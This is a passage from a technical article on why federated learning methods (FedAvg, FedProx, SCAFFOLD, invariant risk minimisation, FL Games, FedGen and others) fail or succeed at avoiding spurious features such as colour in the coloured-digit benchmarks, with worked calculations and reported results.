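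With a single spurious feature, averaging barely helped because both networks learned the same feature and made the same mistakes. Case (a) is similar because every client's model follows colour in the same direction.

The digit experiment averaged predictions, whereas FedAvg averages weights. In Lin and colleagues' simplified model, the two methods are equivalent if the networks share no features. If they do share features, averaging the weights gives those features extra influence, which helps if they are all invariant but hurts if any are spurious.

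Weight averaging also works on ordinary photographs. One method averages the weights of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, with those of a copy fine-tuned on the photograph collection ImageNet. On five variants of ImageNet with unusual images, the averaged model scored 63.0%, compared with 58.1% for the original and 53.8% for the fine-tuned copy. It correctly classified many images that both of the others got wrong.

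This mechanism may help federations where each client has a different misleading feature, but it depends on the features failing independently. It would not help on a new client where most of them reversed together. It also works poorly when one model is much more confident than the others and dominates the average, as an overconfident client's model might in a federation.

### Experiments with longer local training

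Venkateswaran and colleagues varied the number of local epochs per round from 20 to 140 on each of their five datasets and ran each algorithm until it converged. FedAvg's test accuracy fell as the number of local epochs increased.

FedAvg's accuracy also fell in the control, where the training data lacked the planted spurious features, so at least part of the decline must come from drift in general rather than greater reliance on those features. The accuracy of FedProx, a variant that penalises clients for moving far from the shared weights, declined as well. The researchers' own method, which tries to suppress spurious features during local training, often improved with more epochs, presumably because it had longer to identify them.

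Even the experiment's shortest setting, 20 epochs, allows a lot of drift, so the results also don't show what happens between a single local step and 20 epochs. The planted features predicted the label in the same direction throughout the training data, as in case (a), so the one-weight formula gives no reason to expect that any setting would have removed them.

Other work suggests that the best number of local steps depends on the conditions. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Theoretically Quantify the Impacts of Local Updates*, calculated the error of FedAvg for linear models with random inputs. In some conditions, such as when the labels contain no noise and each local step uses a fresh batch of fixed size, more steps always helped. In others, they helped only up to a certain number. In one simulation, the best number rose from 15 with 3 clients to 19 with 10 and 27 with 25, perhaps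 because averaging over more clients removes more of the noise that local training adds.

In that analysis, all clients draw inputs from the same distribution, so their curvature is the same on average and the reweighting described above does not arise. The number of local steps matters instead because it affects the balance between learning and noise. Ju and colleagues also measure error as the distance from a target that, when clients have equal amounts of data, is the average of their true weights. By that measure, a model that gave colour a weight of 0.7 would have no error on two clients whose true weights for colour were 0.6 and 0.8.

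## Why correcting drift or reweighting clients does not remove the problem

Many variants of FedAvg are designed for clients whose data differ. Some limit or correct client drift, so that local steps have less effect on where training converges. Others change each client's weight in the average. Neither approach removes the failure on the standard coloured digits, because colour predicts the label better than shape on both training clients, and therefore in every mixture of them.

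### FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedBN

FedProx (2020) penalises a client for moving away from the server's model. As Venkateswaran and colleagues describe it, client k minimises

Fₖ(v) + (μ/2)‖v − wₜ‖²,

where wₜ is the server's model at the start of the round and μ sets the strength of the penalty. With μ = 0, this is FedAvg.

In the one-weight model with curvatures aₖ and optima bₖ, a client that fully minimises this penalised loss moves a fraction aₖ/(aₖ + μ) of the way to its own optimum. Training converges to the average of the clients' optima, weighted by these fractions. The table shows the result for two clients with curvatures of 4 and 1.

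| Penalty μ | Optima +0.6 and +0.8 | Optima +1 and −1 | Optima +0.25 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Very large | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

A stronger penalty brings FedAvg closer to FedSGD's solution, the pooled minimum shown in the bottom row. In the last column, this restores the cancellation that drift had undone. In the middle column, it makes the model rely more on colour. In the first column, where each colour is associated with the same label on both clients, the penalty has little effect.

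SCAFFOLD, also from 2020, corrects the direction of each local step. Let gₖ be client k's gradient at the server's model and ḡ the weighted average of these gradients. The local step becomes

vₖ ← vₖ − η(∇Fₖ(vₖ) − gₖ + ḡ).

At the start of a round, vₖ equals the server's model, so the first two terms cancel and every client steps along the pooled gradient ḡ. At the pooled minimum, ḡ is zero, so no client moves, however many local steps it takes. In practice, the clients and the server use control variates, which are estimates of gₖ and ḡ from earlier rounds.

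Each client has to store its estimate between rounds. In *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, Wang and colleagues point out that a phone may take part in training only once, so methods that rely on this suit a few hospitals better than millions of phones.

FedBN (2021) addresses a different problem, in which input images look different from one client to another. Many image networks have batch-normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each unit's output to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images, then apply a learned scale and offset. In FedBN, each client keeps its own version of these layers, and the server averages only the other weights. If one hospital's scanner produces brighter images, that hospital's layers can compensate.

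Such layers have little to correct in the coloured digits. Labels are balanced and colour flips are equally likely for both labels, so about half the images are red on every client, whatever its flip rate. A unit that responds only to colour therefore has the same mean and spread on every client. The clients differ in how colour relates to the label, and normalisation does not use the labels. FedBN also does not settle which normalisation layers a held-out client should use, since that client has not trained any.

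### What perfect drift correction would achieve

If a correction removed the effect of drift completely, FedAvg would reach the same pooled minimum as FedSGD, but in fewer rounds. On the coloured digits, the model at that minimum relies on colour and is right on about 10% of the test client's images.

SCAFFOLD shows the difficulty most clearly. At the pooled minimum, the two clients' gradients still differ on colour, which is evidence that the colour correlation varies between clients. FedSGD loses this evidence when it averages the gradients. SCAFFOLD computes each client's deviation from the average, gₖ − ḡ, but then subtracts it from that client's step so that it has no effect on the model.

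Correcting drift can still help with spurious features if opposite correlations cancel in the pooled data, as in the last column of the table. But this depends on the pooled minimum being a good model.

The argument holds less strictly for neural networks because their loss has many minima, and a corrected run might end at a different one from FedSGD. But FedProx and SCAFFOLD treat colour and shape the same way, so there is no particular reason to expect that minimum to use shape. Gupta and colleagues warn that these methods are not designed to find causal features and may fail on data outside the clients' combined distribution.

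### FedProx and FedBN on the coloured digits

Gupta and colleagues ran FedProx and FedBN on their four datasets, and on Colored MNIST both had higher test accuracy than FedAvg, which at first seems to contradict this argument. Each table cell gives training accuracy followed by test accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | FedAvg | FedProx | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 84.45 / 12.52 | 99.56 / 29.31 | 99.75 / 47.16 |
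| Colored Fashion MNIST | 86.23 / 13.33 | 99.87 / 29.41 | 99.79 / 41.24 |
| Spurious CIFAR10 | 85.41 / 13.11 | 99.67 / 24.76 | 95.24 / 25.16 |
| Colored dSprites | 99.21 / 22.56 | 85.17 / 11.12 | 98.09 / 25.19 |

The training scores suggest another explanation, which is that the network memorised individual labels. FedProx scored 99.56%, far above the 85% limit for a general rule. On 3.75% of the training images, or about 2,250 of the 60,000, colour and shape both indicate the wrong label, so the network could classify these correctly only by memorising them. FedProx's model got only about 260 training images wrong in total, so it must have memorised about 2,000 of the 2,250.

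Memorising also raises test accuracy, because a network that has memorised exceptions to the colour rule follows it less strictly on new images. A network could reach FedProx's score of 29.31% just by going against the colour rule on a random 24% of the test images.

The dSprites row supports this explanation because the pattern reverses there, with FedAvg memorising the training labels and beating FedProx by 11 points in test accuracy. Across the table, test accuracy is between 11% and 13% where training accuracy is near 85%, and between 23% and 47% where it is above 95%. Test accuracy therefore depends more on whether the network memorised its training labels than on which algorithm trained it.

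FedBN's 47.16% is harder to interpret because two different models would get this score. One follows shape on 57% of the images and colour on the rest. The other predicts against colour on a random 46% of the images and follows it on the rest, which is close to guessing. A test client with a flip rate of 0.5 would distinguish them, because the first model would score about 64% and the second 50%. FedBN may well have learned some shape, but a test score below chance cannot show that it did.

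Differences in training length would also matter, because networks memorise more as training continues. Gupta and colleagues do not give the number of rounds or epochs for FedAvg, FedProx or FedBN. Their rule is to stop training once the training accuracy has oscillated and then fallen below a threshold, which makes sense for their own method but not obviously for these three. The May 2022 version of the paper has the same FedAvg scores for the first three datasets but no results for FedProx or FedBN, so the researchers probably ran those later. FedProx's penalty should, if anything, slow memorisation, so longer training or different settings are a likely reason for its near-perfect training accuracy.

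### FedProx on other data

FedProx gained nothing on the sentences with misleading punctuation. Venkateswaran and colleagues report 75.0% in training and 9.6% in the test, compared with 83.3% and 9.6% for FedAvg. They stopped each run when it had converged, had started to diverge or had gone on for enough rounds, and neither algorithm exceeded the roughly 85% that punctuation alone allows. (FedProx's training score is oddly low for a model that follows the punctuation.)

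On the other four datasets, FedProx's test accuracy ranged from 0.5 percentage points below FedAvg's to 2.3 points above it. It was still 17 to 22 points below the accuracy of FedAvg trained without the planted feature.

FedProx also does not consistently help when each client has its own spurious feature. In *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022) gave every client a different scheme for colouring the ten digits and tested on a scheme that no training client had used. When each client also held only two digits, FedProx scored 86.84% and FedAvg 86.77% with 10 clients. With 500 clients, FedProx scored 83.15% and FedAvg 84.48%.

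Németh and colleagues found that FedProx and FedAvg had almost equal worst-group accuracy on their bird photographs (31.57% and 31.72%) and on one of their sets of dog pictures (84.43% and 85.09%). FedProx did better on their coloured digits, with 91.36% compared with 87.58%, but each method had only three runs and FedAvg's standard deviation was 2.38 points. Both scores are high because that dataset includes clients where colour is uninformative or reversed. None of these papers reports results for SCAFFOLD, so the case against it rests on the theoretical argument.

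### Training for the worst mixture of clients

Drift correction leaves the pooled loss as the target. Agnostic federated learning changes the target. Mohri and colleagues propose choosing the model whose loss is smallest on the worst mixture of clients:

minimise over w the maximum over λ of Σₖ λₖFₖ(w),

where the λₖ are the clients' shares of the mixture. For a fixed model, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss. The training algorithm alternates between improving the model and giving more weight to clients on which it does badly.

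Mohri and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two clients that hold copies of a single input. The label is always 1 on the first client and is 0 half the time on the second. A model that gives label 1 a probability of 75% minimizes the pooled loss, with a log loss of 0.29 on the first client and 0.84 on the second. The agnostic solution gives label 1 a probability of 50%, which lowers the loss on the harder second client to 0.69 but raises the loss on the first to the same value.

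On the standard coloured digits, a model that follows colour has a higher loss on the client with a flip rate of 0.2 than on the client with a flip rate of 0.1, so the agnostic solution is the best model for the 0.2 client. On that client, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and shape 75%, so the model still follows colour. When the two disagree, it assigns a probability of 57% to the label that colour indicates, compared with 65% for the pooled model.

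The lower confidence reduces the log loss on the test client from 1.38 to 1.17, but accuracy would still be 10%, and a model that always gave both labels a probability of 50% would have a log loss of only 0.69 there. These figures are calculations for the ideal model, because neither Gupta and colleagues nor Venkateswaran and colleagues ran agnostic federated learning. The method protects against every mixture of the training clients, but the test client is not such a mixture.

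### When weighting clients does help

The outcome changes if the correlation does not hold on some training client. In the federation where fifteen clients have a flip rate of 0.1 and a sixteenth has a flip rate of 0.9, FedSGD learns to predict the label from colour. The worst mixture gives the sixteenth client half the total weight, which makes colour useless for predicting the label. The agnostic solution therefore relies on shape and has 75% accuracy on every client. Average accuracy on the training clients falls from 85% to 75%, but accuracy on a new client with reversed colours rises from 10% to 75%.

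The model can learn to rely on shape even without a reversed client. With 25% label noise, the worst mixture is the one with a flip rate closest to 0.5, and the model relies on shape if that rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. A single client with a flip rate of 0.3 is enough, because shape is the better predictor on that client's data.

Experiments give this some support. When Németh and colleagues trained on the clients with the highest loss in each round instead of random ones, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs rose from 42.42% to 56.75%. A few clients had many more birds on the unusual background than the rest. On the coloured digits, where accuracy was already high, the gain was less than one point.

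However, a client may have a high loss because its labels are careless or its scanner is poor, rather than because it has useful counterexamples. If shape is especially uninformative on that client but colour is not, giving that client more weight makes the model rely more on colour. Once a network has memorised every training label, the loss is close to zero on all clients, so there is no worst client to emphasise.

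### Weighting groups within each client

In the standard coloured digits, counterexamples make up only 10% to 20% of each client's images. Weighting whole clients cannot make these images dominate training, because a client's weight applies equally to its much larger number of ordinary images.

Group-robust training instead weights the images within a client. It divides them into four groups, one for each combination of label and colour, and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. If all four groups have equal weight, colour no longer predicts the label on either client. The best model then uses shape and scores 75% on the test client, even though no training client has reversed colours.

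*Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* tested a federated version of this in October 2026. Each of ten clients keeps its own group weights and never sends them to the server. During local training, a client updates the model to lower the weighted loss and updates the group weights to raise it, keeping them within a set distance of equal weighting. The server averages only the models. The paper also tested a version where all clients share one set of group weights, for comparison.

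| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated training | 0.19% | 53.00% |
| Shared group weights | 52.23% | 57.23% |
| Separate group weights on each client | 72.37% | 75.63% |

In 20% of the training images, colour did not follow the usual pattern, and these examples were enough to change what the network learned. In the last row, worst-group accuracy is only about three points below the average, so the model's errors no longer depend much on colour. But without label noise, a good shape classifier would score close to 100%, so the remaining errors probably mean that the network had not finished learning shape after 100 rounds.

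The reason for the improvement is less clear. The paper argues that averaging clients' weights makes little sense when the clients hold different groups, because the weights then have no common meaning. But in this experiment the researchers split the data so that every client had enough examples of all four groups, so the poor result with shared weights is surprising. Much of the gain from separate weights might also come from starting with equal weights rather than from searching for the worst group. A run with the weights fixed at equal values would have tested this.

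Group weighting also requires someone to identify the spurious feature in advance and record its value for every training image. Németh and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the spurious attributes are known. Weighting also cannot create missing examples. If every red image in the federation has label 1 and every green one has label 0, two of the four groups are empty, and no choice of weights will separate colour from the label.

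## Methods that use disagreement between clients

Unlike group weighting, some methods infer which features are spurious from the differences between clients, which FedSGD and FedAvg average away. These methods aim to keep a feature only if the same weight on it is best for every client. Researchers have implemented this as a penalty on the loss, a game between the clients, and a mask that blocks some updates. On the coloured digits, the penalty and the game raise test accuracy from about 10% to between 60% and 68%, but it is not always clear that the gain comes from using disagreement between clients.

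### One classifier that is optimal on every client

Arjovsky and colleagues gave the principle an exact form in 2019, under the name invariant risk minimisation. They split the model into two parts. The representation Φ computes features from the input, and the classifier w predicts the label from those features. In the notation of *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, adapted to clients, training should

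minimise Σₖ Fₖ(w∘Φ) over w and Φ,
on the condition that, for every client k, no other classifier on the same Φ has a lower loss Fₖ than w.

On the coloured digits, the best log-odds weights for each client show which representations meet this condition.

| Features in the representation | Best weights, client 1 (flip rate 0.2) | Best weights, client 2 (flip rate 0.1) | One classifier optimal on both? |
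|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.39 | 2.20 | No |
| Shape | 1.10 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Shape and colour | 1.10 and 1.39 | 1.10 and 2.20 | No |
| None | – | – | Yes |

A model with no features also meets the condition, because it gives both labels a probability of 50% on every client. The shape model has the lower log loss (0.56 compared with 0.69), so it is the solution. If both clients instead have a flip rate of 0.15, the best colour weight is 1.73 on each, so the rule keeps colour. FedSGD gives the same answer in both cases.

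### Turning the condition into a penalty

Checking the condition directly would mean training new classifiers for every candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that needs only one derivative per client. If f is the model's output, the new objective is

Σₖ [Fₖ(f) + λ (dFₖ(s·f)/ds at s = 1)²].

The factor s makes all the predictions more or less confident. If changing s would lower a client's loss, the derivative is not zero, which adds a penalty with weight λ to the training objective.

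A model that uses only colour, with the pooled weight of 1.73, has a derivative of +0.087 on client 1, where it is overconfident, and −0.087 on client 2, where it is underconfident. The shape model has a derivative of zero on both. The squares of the colour model's derivatives add up to only 0.015, while its average loss across the two clients is 0.14 lower than the shape model's, so the shape model has the lower total only if λ is at least about 19.

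*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* reports that, with pooled data, this method scored 62.75% on the reversed test environment, compared with 10.45% for ordinary training. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.59 points over ten runs. Minimising the loss on the worst environment reached only 15.24%, which agrees with the calculation for agnostic federated learning.

The penalty is also weaker than the condition it replaces, because it tests only whether rescaling the outputs would help. In the two-bit version of the digits with squared error, some models that use colour incur no penalty when label noise is below about 15%. In Kamath and colleagues' example, with 10% label noise and flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25, a model with weights of 0.63 on shape and 0.33 on colour has a derivative of zero on both clients and a lower training loss than the shape model, so a large λ would not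 remove it. On a client with a flip rate of 0.9, this model is still right 90% of the time, but its squared loss is 0.38, about twice the shape model's. With the benchmark's 25% label noise, no model that uses colour avoids the penalty.

Francis and colleagues brought the penalty into federated learning in 2021 with CausalFed. As in their experiment with ordinary training, the clients send the server their labels and the network's internal representations of their images. The server now adds the penalty to the loss and returns a gradient, which the clients use to update their networks. A second version instead penalizes the distance between the representations of randomly paired images from different clients.

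The first version scored 60.3% on the reversed digits and the second 65.62%, compared with 11% for FedAvg. Training accuracy fell to about 60% in both. A simulated attacker trying to tell whether an image was in the training data was right 79.21% of the time against FedAvg and 56.9% against the first version.

That test does not measure what the server could learn from the representations and labels, and Francis and colleagues acknowledge that sharing representations may be a privacy concern. As an alternative, they suggest that the server send every client the same small dataset, which covers several environments. Each client then calculates the penalty on this dataset and its own data. However, many federations have no such dataset for the server to send.

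For the first version, sharing representations is not mathematically necessary. The objective is a sum with one term per client, and client k can calculate its own term. The clients could send the gradients of these terms, and the server could average them as in FedSGD. (The second version does need data from two clients at once.)

Several local steps would undermine the penalty, however. A client training alone can bring its penalty to zero at its own optimum, where the colour weight is 1.39 on client 1 and 2.20 on client 2. The penalty discourages reliance on colour only while both clients have to use the same weights. With long local training, the server would average two models that each satisfy the penalty on their own client's data but still rely on colour.

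### A game between the clients

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, every environment has its own classifier, and the model's output is the average of all the classifiers' outputs. Training updates the classifiers one at a time, each to lower the combined model's loss on its own environment's data. Game theorists call this update a best response. Training reaches a Nash equilibrium when no environment can lower its loss by changing only its own classifier.

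The paper proves that, for a broad class of classifiers, the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. This is because each environment can move the combined model anywhere by changing its own part. If the combined model is not optimal for some environment, that environment can improve it, so the model is not at an equilibrium.

An equilibrium might not exist, though. Suppose each digit client contributes a colour weight and the model uses the sum of the two. Client 1 starts with 1.39. Client 2 adds 0.81 to reach its optimum of 2.20. Client 1 then lowers its weight by 0.81 to bring the total back to 1.39, client 2 raises its weight by the same amount, and they keep repeating these steps. The individual weights grow without limit in opposite directions, while the total alternates between 1.39 and 2.20.

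In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020) proved that an equilibrium always exists if each environment's weights stay within fixed bounds. They derived the equilibrium for linear regression with two environments, assuming that any feature whose best weight differs between environments is uncorrelated with the other features.

- If a feature's best weights have opposite signs in the two environments, its total weight at equilibrium is zero.
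- If they have the same sign, the total is whichever is closer to zero.

The game therefore removes a spurious feature in case (b), where the correlations have opposite directions. Each client minimises its own average loss, so this holds even if one client has far more data, unlike with FedSGD.

In case (a), the game reduces the weight on colour but doesn't remove it. If the model uses only colour, the clients' best weights under squared error are 0.6 and 0.8, and the game ends at 0.6 instead of FedSGD's 0.7. Adding shape breaks the assumption about correlations, because both features depend on the label, but the two-bit version is simple enough to solve directly. The equilibrium weights are 0.30 on shape and 0.51 on colour. Colour still decides every prediction, so the model would score about 10% on the reversed client.

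In one experiment, Ahuja and colleagues almost eliminated a spurious feature whose relation to the label had the same direction in both environments. The ideal weights were 1 on the cause and 0 on the spurious feature. The game reached 0.95 and 0.05, compared with 0.34 and 0.67 for ordinary training and 0.63 and 0.44 for invariant risk minimisation. But this experiment, unlike the standard coloured digits, included an environment where the cause predicted the label almost perfectly, so the best weight on the spurious feature there was already close to zero.

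### FL Games and its scores

Gupta and colleagues adapted the game to federated learning in 2022, with each client as a player. They made three main changes:

- All clients can update their classifiers in parallel, since waiting for each client in turn would be slow in a large federation.
- Each client keeps a memory buffer of the other clients' recent classifiers and also responds to their average, which makes the oscillations less frequent.
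- In versions with a shared trainable representation, the clients compute its gradient on all their data instead of a small batch, so that training needs fewer rounds.

The table shows results for the eight versions on Colored MNIST, using the complete set of training scores in the May 2022 version of Gupta and colleagues' paper. In the "fixed" versions, the classifiers work directly on the pixels. The last column is an estimate, explained below, of accuracy on a client where colour is random.

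| Representation | Updates | Memory buffer | Training | Test | Estimate at flip rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | In turn | No | 55.76% | 66.56% | 61% |
| Fixed | In turn | Yes | 62.83% | 66.83% | 65% |
| Fixed | Parallel | No | 58.03% | 67.14% | 62% |
| Fixed | Parallel | Yes | 61.07% | 67.21% | 64% |
| Trained | In turn | No | 56.40% | 63.78% | 60% |
| Trained | In turn | Yes | 61.03% | 65.81% | 63% |
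| Trained | Parallel | No | 52.89% | 68.34% | 60% |
| Trained | Parallel | Yes | 63.11% | 65.73% | 64% |

All eight versions do far better than FedAvg, but they all score higher in testing than in training. A model that ignored colour would score about the same on both, as the greyscale network in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* did, with 71.81% in training and 71.36% in testing.

The two scores allow an estimate of how the models use colour. Colour matches the label on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. If x is a model's accuracy on matching images and y its accuracy on the others, then training accuracy is 0.85x + 0.15y and test accuracy is 0.1x + 0.9y. Solving these equations for the version with the best test score gives x = 50% and y = 70%. That model partly uses colour in the opposite direction to the training correlation, which raises its score on a test client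 with reversed colours.

If colour were random, each model's accuracy would be the average of x and y. By this measure, the version with the best test score is one of the worst, and the memory buffer raises every version's accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The estimated accuracies of 60% to 65% are well below the greyscale network's 71%, but they show that the models learned a good deal about shape.

Results on the other datasets were mixed. On the coloured clothing, the best version scored 75.18% in training and 71.81% in the test, so it relied little on colour. On the photographs with a black patch, test accuracy ranged from 45.36% to 54.71%, where guessing would give 50%.

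The theory for linear models predicts that the combined model should still rely on colour at equilibrium, so the networks probably succeed because of when training stops. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, the combined model for the clothing images first learned colour. It then alternated between a state with about 88% training accuracy, in which its predictions followed colour closely, and a state with about 75% accuracy, in which they had almost no correlation with colour. The rule of stopping when accuracy falls below a threshold, which Gupta and colleagues also used, is meant to end training in the second state. The researchers chose the threshold by looking at the accuracy plot.

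The rule does not use the test data, but it depends on knowing that lower training accuracy is a good sign. On the benchmark, the researchers know that a model using only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. A group of hospitals would not know the equivalent figure, and a drop in accuracy could equally mean that the model had lost an invariant feature.

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave each client more local computation on the coloured digits, which brought its update closer to an exact best response. Training became more stable but test accuracy fell, as we would expect if the equilibrium relies more on colour than the model does at the best points of the oscillation.

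### Masks on the clients' updates

A sign-agreement mask compares the clients' updates for each model weight. If nearly all the updates have the same sign, the server applies their average. If the signs conflict, it leaves the weight unchanged. Parascandolo and colleagues called this an AND-mask and compared ordinary averaging to a logical OR.

On the standard digits, both clients' first updates raise the colour weight, by 0.30 and 0.40 times the step size, so the mask keeps them. The signs conflict only when the weight reaches about 1.39, client 1's optimum. An idealised mask would stop the weight there, while FedSGD takes it to 1.73. But 1.39 is still larger than the shape weight of 1.10, so the model classifies by colour and gets 10% of the reversed client's images right.

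Agnostic federated learning also ends at client 1's best model, and the bounded game chooses the smaller of the two colour weights when colour is the only feature. All three methods limit the model's reliance on colour to roughly the level supported by the client with the weakest colour correlation. This limit is too loose when colour predicts the label better than shape even on that client.

A mask can remove features in the other two cases. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the first updates have opposite signs, so the colour weight stays at zero regardless of how much data each client has. The mask also removes a white square that appears on only one of five clients, because too few clients agree on it. But the mask depends on how many clients agree, so a single reversed client among sixteen has no effect, although it was enough for agnostic federated learning.

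Tenison and colleagues used the mask in federated learning in 2021, with a threshold of 80% agreement. Their server first averages the clients' weights as in FedAvg and then takes an additional step along the masked gradient. The mask does not affect the averaging, so the model can still learn to rely on colour through that step. They reported their results only in plots.

In their 2022 version, Tenison and colleagues applied a softer mask to the whole update. For each weight, the agreement score is

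A = |average of the signs of the clients' updates|.

If A is at least a threshold τ, the server applies the average update in full. Otherwise, it multiplies the update by A. This soft mask replaced a strict mask because the strict one blocked so many updates that training became slow. In the white-square example, the soft mask multiplies the update by 0.2. This delays learning, but in the simple model the weight still ends at the same value.

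Masking improved FedAvg's accuracy only slightly. On the digits where every client had its own colour scheme, when each client had only two of the ten digits, masking raised accuracy by about 2 points, to 89.17% with 10 clients and 86.22% with 500. When each client had all ten digits, the gains were 1 to 1.5 points. Masking also helped on data without planted spurious features, for instance raising accuracy from 51.65% to 53.83% on a set of photographs in 100 classes. The improvement on the coloured digits may therefore come partly from better training in general.

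### FedGen's mask on the input features

FedGen, a method by Venkateswaran and colleagues, masks the inputs instead of the updates. It assumes that the weight on an invariant feature settles during training, while the weight on a spurious feature keeps changing because its best value depends on the data.

1. Each client starts with a mask value of 1 for every input feature.
2. During local training, it tracks the variance of each feature's weight.
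3. After a warm-up period, it repeatedly adds to each mask value the average variance of all features minus α times the feature's own variance. Stable features gain and unstable ones lose.
4. It converts the mask values to numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies the inputs by them.
5. The server averages both the model weights and the masks.

The local loss also includes a penalty similar to the one in invariant risk minimisation.

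FedGen scored 60.9% on the sentences with misleading punctuation, where FedAvg scored 9.6%. On the other four datasets, it scored between 82.3% and 87.5%. All five scores are within 3 points of what FedAvg scored when trained without the planted feature, which makes FedGen the most successful of these methods on its own benchmarks. Raising the number of training distributions in the news articles from two to eight made almost no difference.

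FedGen's theoretical support is weaker than its empirical results, because the paper's proof that it finds the invariant features assumes that the mask already sets spurious features to 0 and keeps invariant ones at full strength. The method is also sensitive to changes in its components. Removing any one of the factor α, the mask or the penalty brought accuracy on the sentences back to 9.6%.

The variance may also not measure disagreement. A feature that strongly predicts the label may have an unstable weight simply because the weight moves a long way during training. Running FedGen with punctuation that was equally reliable in all the training data would test this. If the mask still removed the punctuation, the cause would be something other than differences between distributions.

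The planted features were also separate inputs, so a mask can switch each one off individually. In a coloured digit, the same pixels carry both colour and shape. Masking the red channel would not hide the colour, because it would blank out red digits but leave green ones visible.

### Local biases and personal models

FedBEAL addresses an easier problem, in which each client has its own bias that the pooled data do not share. *Bias-Eliminating Augmentation Learning for Debiased Federated Learning* (Xu, Lin and Wang) gives the example of pet owners. In one owner's photographs, all the cats might be orange and all the dogs black, while another owner's photographs show different colours.

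The method assumes that the averaged model depends less on a client's bias than the model that the client trained in the previous round. Each client trains another network to blend pairs of images with different labels. The averaged model should classify the blend like the first image, and the client's own model should classify it like the second. If this works, the blend combines the first image's shape with the second image's colour. The client adds these blends to its training data with the first image's label.

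With ten clients and a bias affecting 99.9% of each client's images, FedBEAL scored 91.99% on coloured digits, compared with 72.67% for FedAvg. On photographs combined with images from other datasets, FedBEAL scored 64.53% and FedAvg scored 36.91%.

Clients that trained alone averaged 14.46% on the digits. FedAvg scored much higher, which is good evidence that repeated averaging can remove local biases when other clients have counterexamples. SCAFFOLD scored 68.41%, below FedAvg, even though perfect drift correction should help when biases cancel in the pooled data.

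Xu and colleagues assume that bias and label have the same relation in the pooled training data as in the test data. This assumption fails for the standard coloured digits. There, the averaged model relies on colour, as a client's own model does, so comparing the two would not separate colour from shape.

Personalised methods instead let each client keep its own model, which avoids sacrificing accuracy on clients where colour will stay reliable. In the idealised digits, the log-odds from shape and colour add, so all clients could share the shape weight of 1.10. Client 1 could add a colour weight of 1.39 and client 2 a colour weight of 2.20, keeping their 80% and 90% accuracy. A new client would start with a colour weight of zero and 75% accuracy. If its colours were reversed, it could learn a weight of −2.20 from enough labelled images and reach 90%.

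Learning the shared weights is the hard part, because averaging removes a spurious feature from them only if the clients' correlations cancel, as they do in *Every Client Is an Environment*. A local colour weight is also reliable only if colour keeps the same correlation with the label in the client's future data.

### When disagreement is enough to identify the invariant features

A method that relies on disagreement between clients can succeed only if the spurious correlation differs between them. If colour has the same flip rate on every client, only outside knowledge can show that colour may not predict the label elsewhere.

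The difference also has to be large enough to measure. With 100 images on each of two clients, the difference between flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 is only about twice its standard error. It would be easy to detect between hospitals with thousands of scans each, but not between two phones with 30 photographs each.

Averaging within a client can also hide differences. Suppose two hospitals each have two departments of equal size, one with a flip rate of 0.1 and the other with a rate of 0.2. Both hospitals then have an overall rate of 0.15, so comparing them does not show that the rate varies between departments. Venkateswaran and colleagues point out that invariant risk minimisation performs much like ordinary training when nobody knows which distribution each example came from. They designed FedGen to work without this information.

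A strict test of invariance also requires an invariant feature to have the same best weight at every client. If one hospital labels its images more carefully, so that label noise is 15% there and 25% elsewhere, the best shape weight is 1.73 at that hospital and 1.10 at the others. The test would then reject shape along with colour, although a sign-agreement mask would keep shape.

Several spurious features can also combine into one that looks invariant. Suppose that colour has flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1 on two clients, and the position of a white square has rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Each feature is more reliable on one client than on the other. But a representation that counts how many of the two features point to label 1 has the same relationship to the label on both clients. On each client, both features are right on 72% of images, both are wrong on 2%, and they disagree on 26%. A classifier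 using this count is optimal on both clients and reaches 85% accuracy, so invariant risk minimisation would select it over shape. A third client where both flip rates were 0.1 would show that the count is not invariant.

The number of clients therefore has to increase with the number of spurious features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves for a linear model that the method can fail unless there are more environments than spurious dimensions. According to Ahuja and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee requires the number of environments to grow linearly with the total number of features. A federation of thousands of phones might have enough clients, but many may have similar data, and repeating the same distribution adds no new information.

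### What the server needs to receive

Many federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. This protects each client's data but also hides the differences between clients. CausalFed is incompatible with secure aggregation because its server receives representations and labels from every client.

FL Games has a related problem, since Gupta and colleagues send each client a copy of every other client's classifier. If the classifiers were linear, sending each client their sum would be enough. But averaging the outputs of several neural networks generally gives a different result from averaging their weights, so each client needs the separate networks. With 1,000 phones, each phone would have to receive 999 networks.

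Some of the other methods can avoid this conflict. The soft mask of Tenison and colleagues depends only on the average update and the average sign, so each client could submit its update and signs through secure aggregation, although this means sending more data. FedGen needs only the averages of the weights and masks. The penalty from invariant risk minimisation also works with sums if each client calculates its own term and sends one gradient per round, but this loses the reduction in communication that McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to achieve.

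## How large the effect is on more realistic data, and how to detect it

Whether any of these methods is worth its cost depends on how badly FedSGD and FedAvg fail outside the standard coloured digits. The drop there from about 85% to about 10% depends on four features of the experiment:

- A quarter of the labels are noise, which limits a model that uses shape to 75% accuracy.
- Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.
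- On the test client, colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time.
- The networks are small and start from random weights, so they must learn to recognise shapes from the benchmark's own images.

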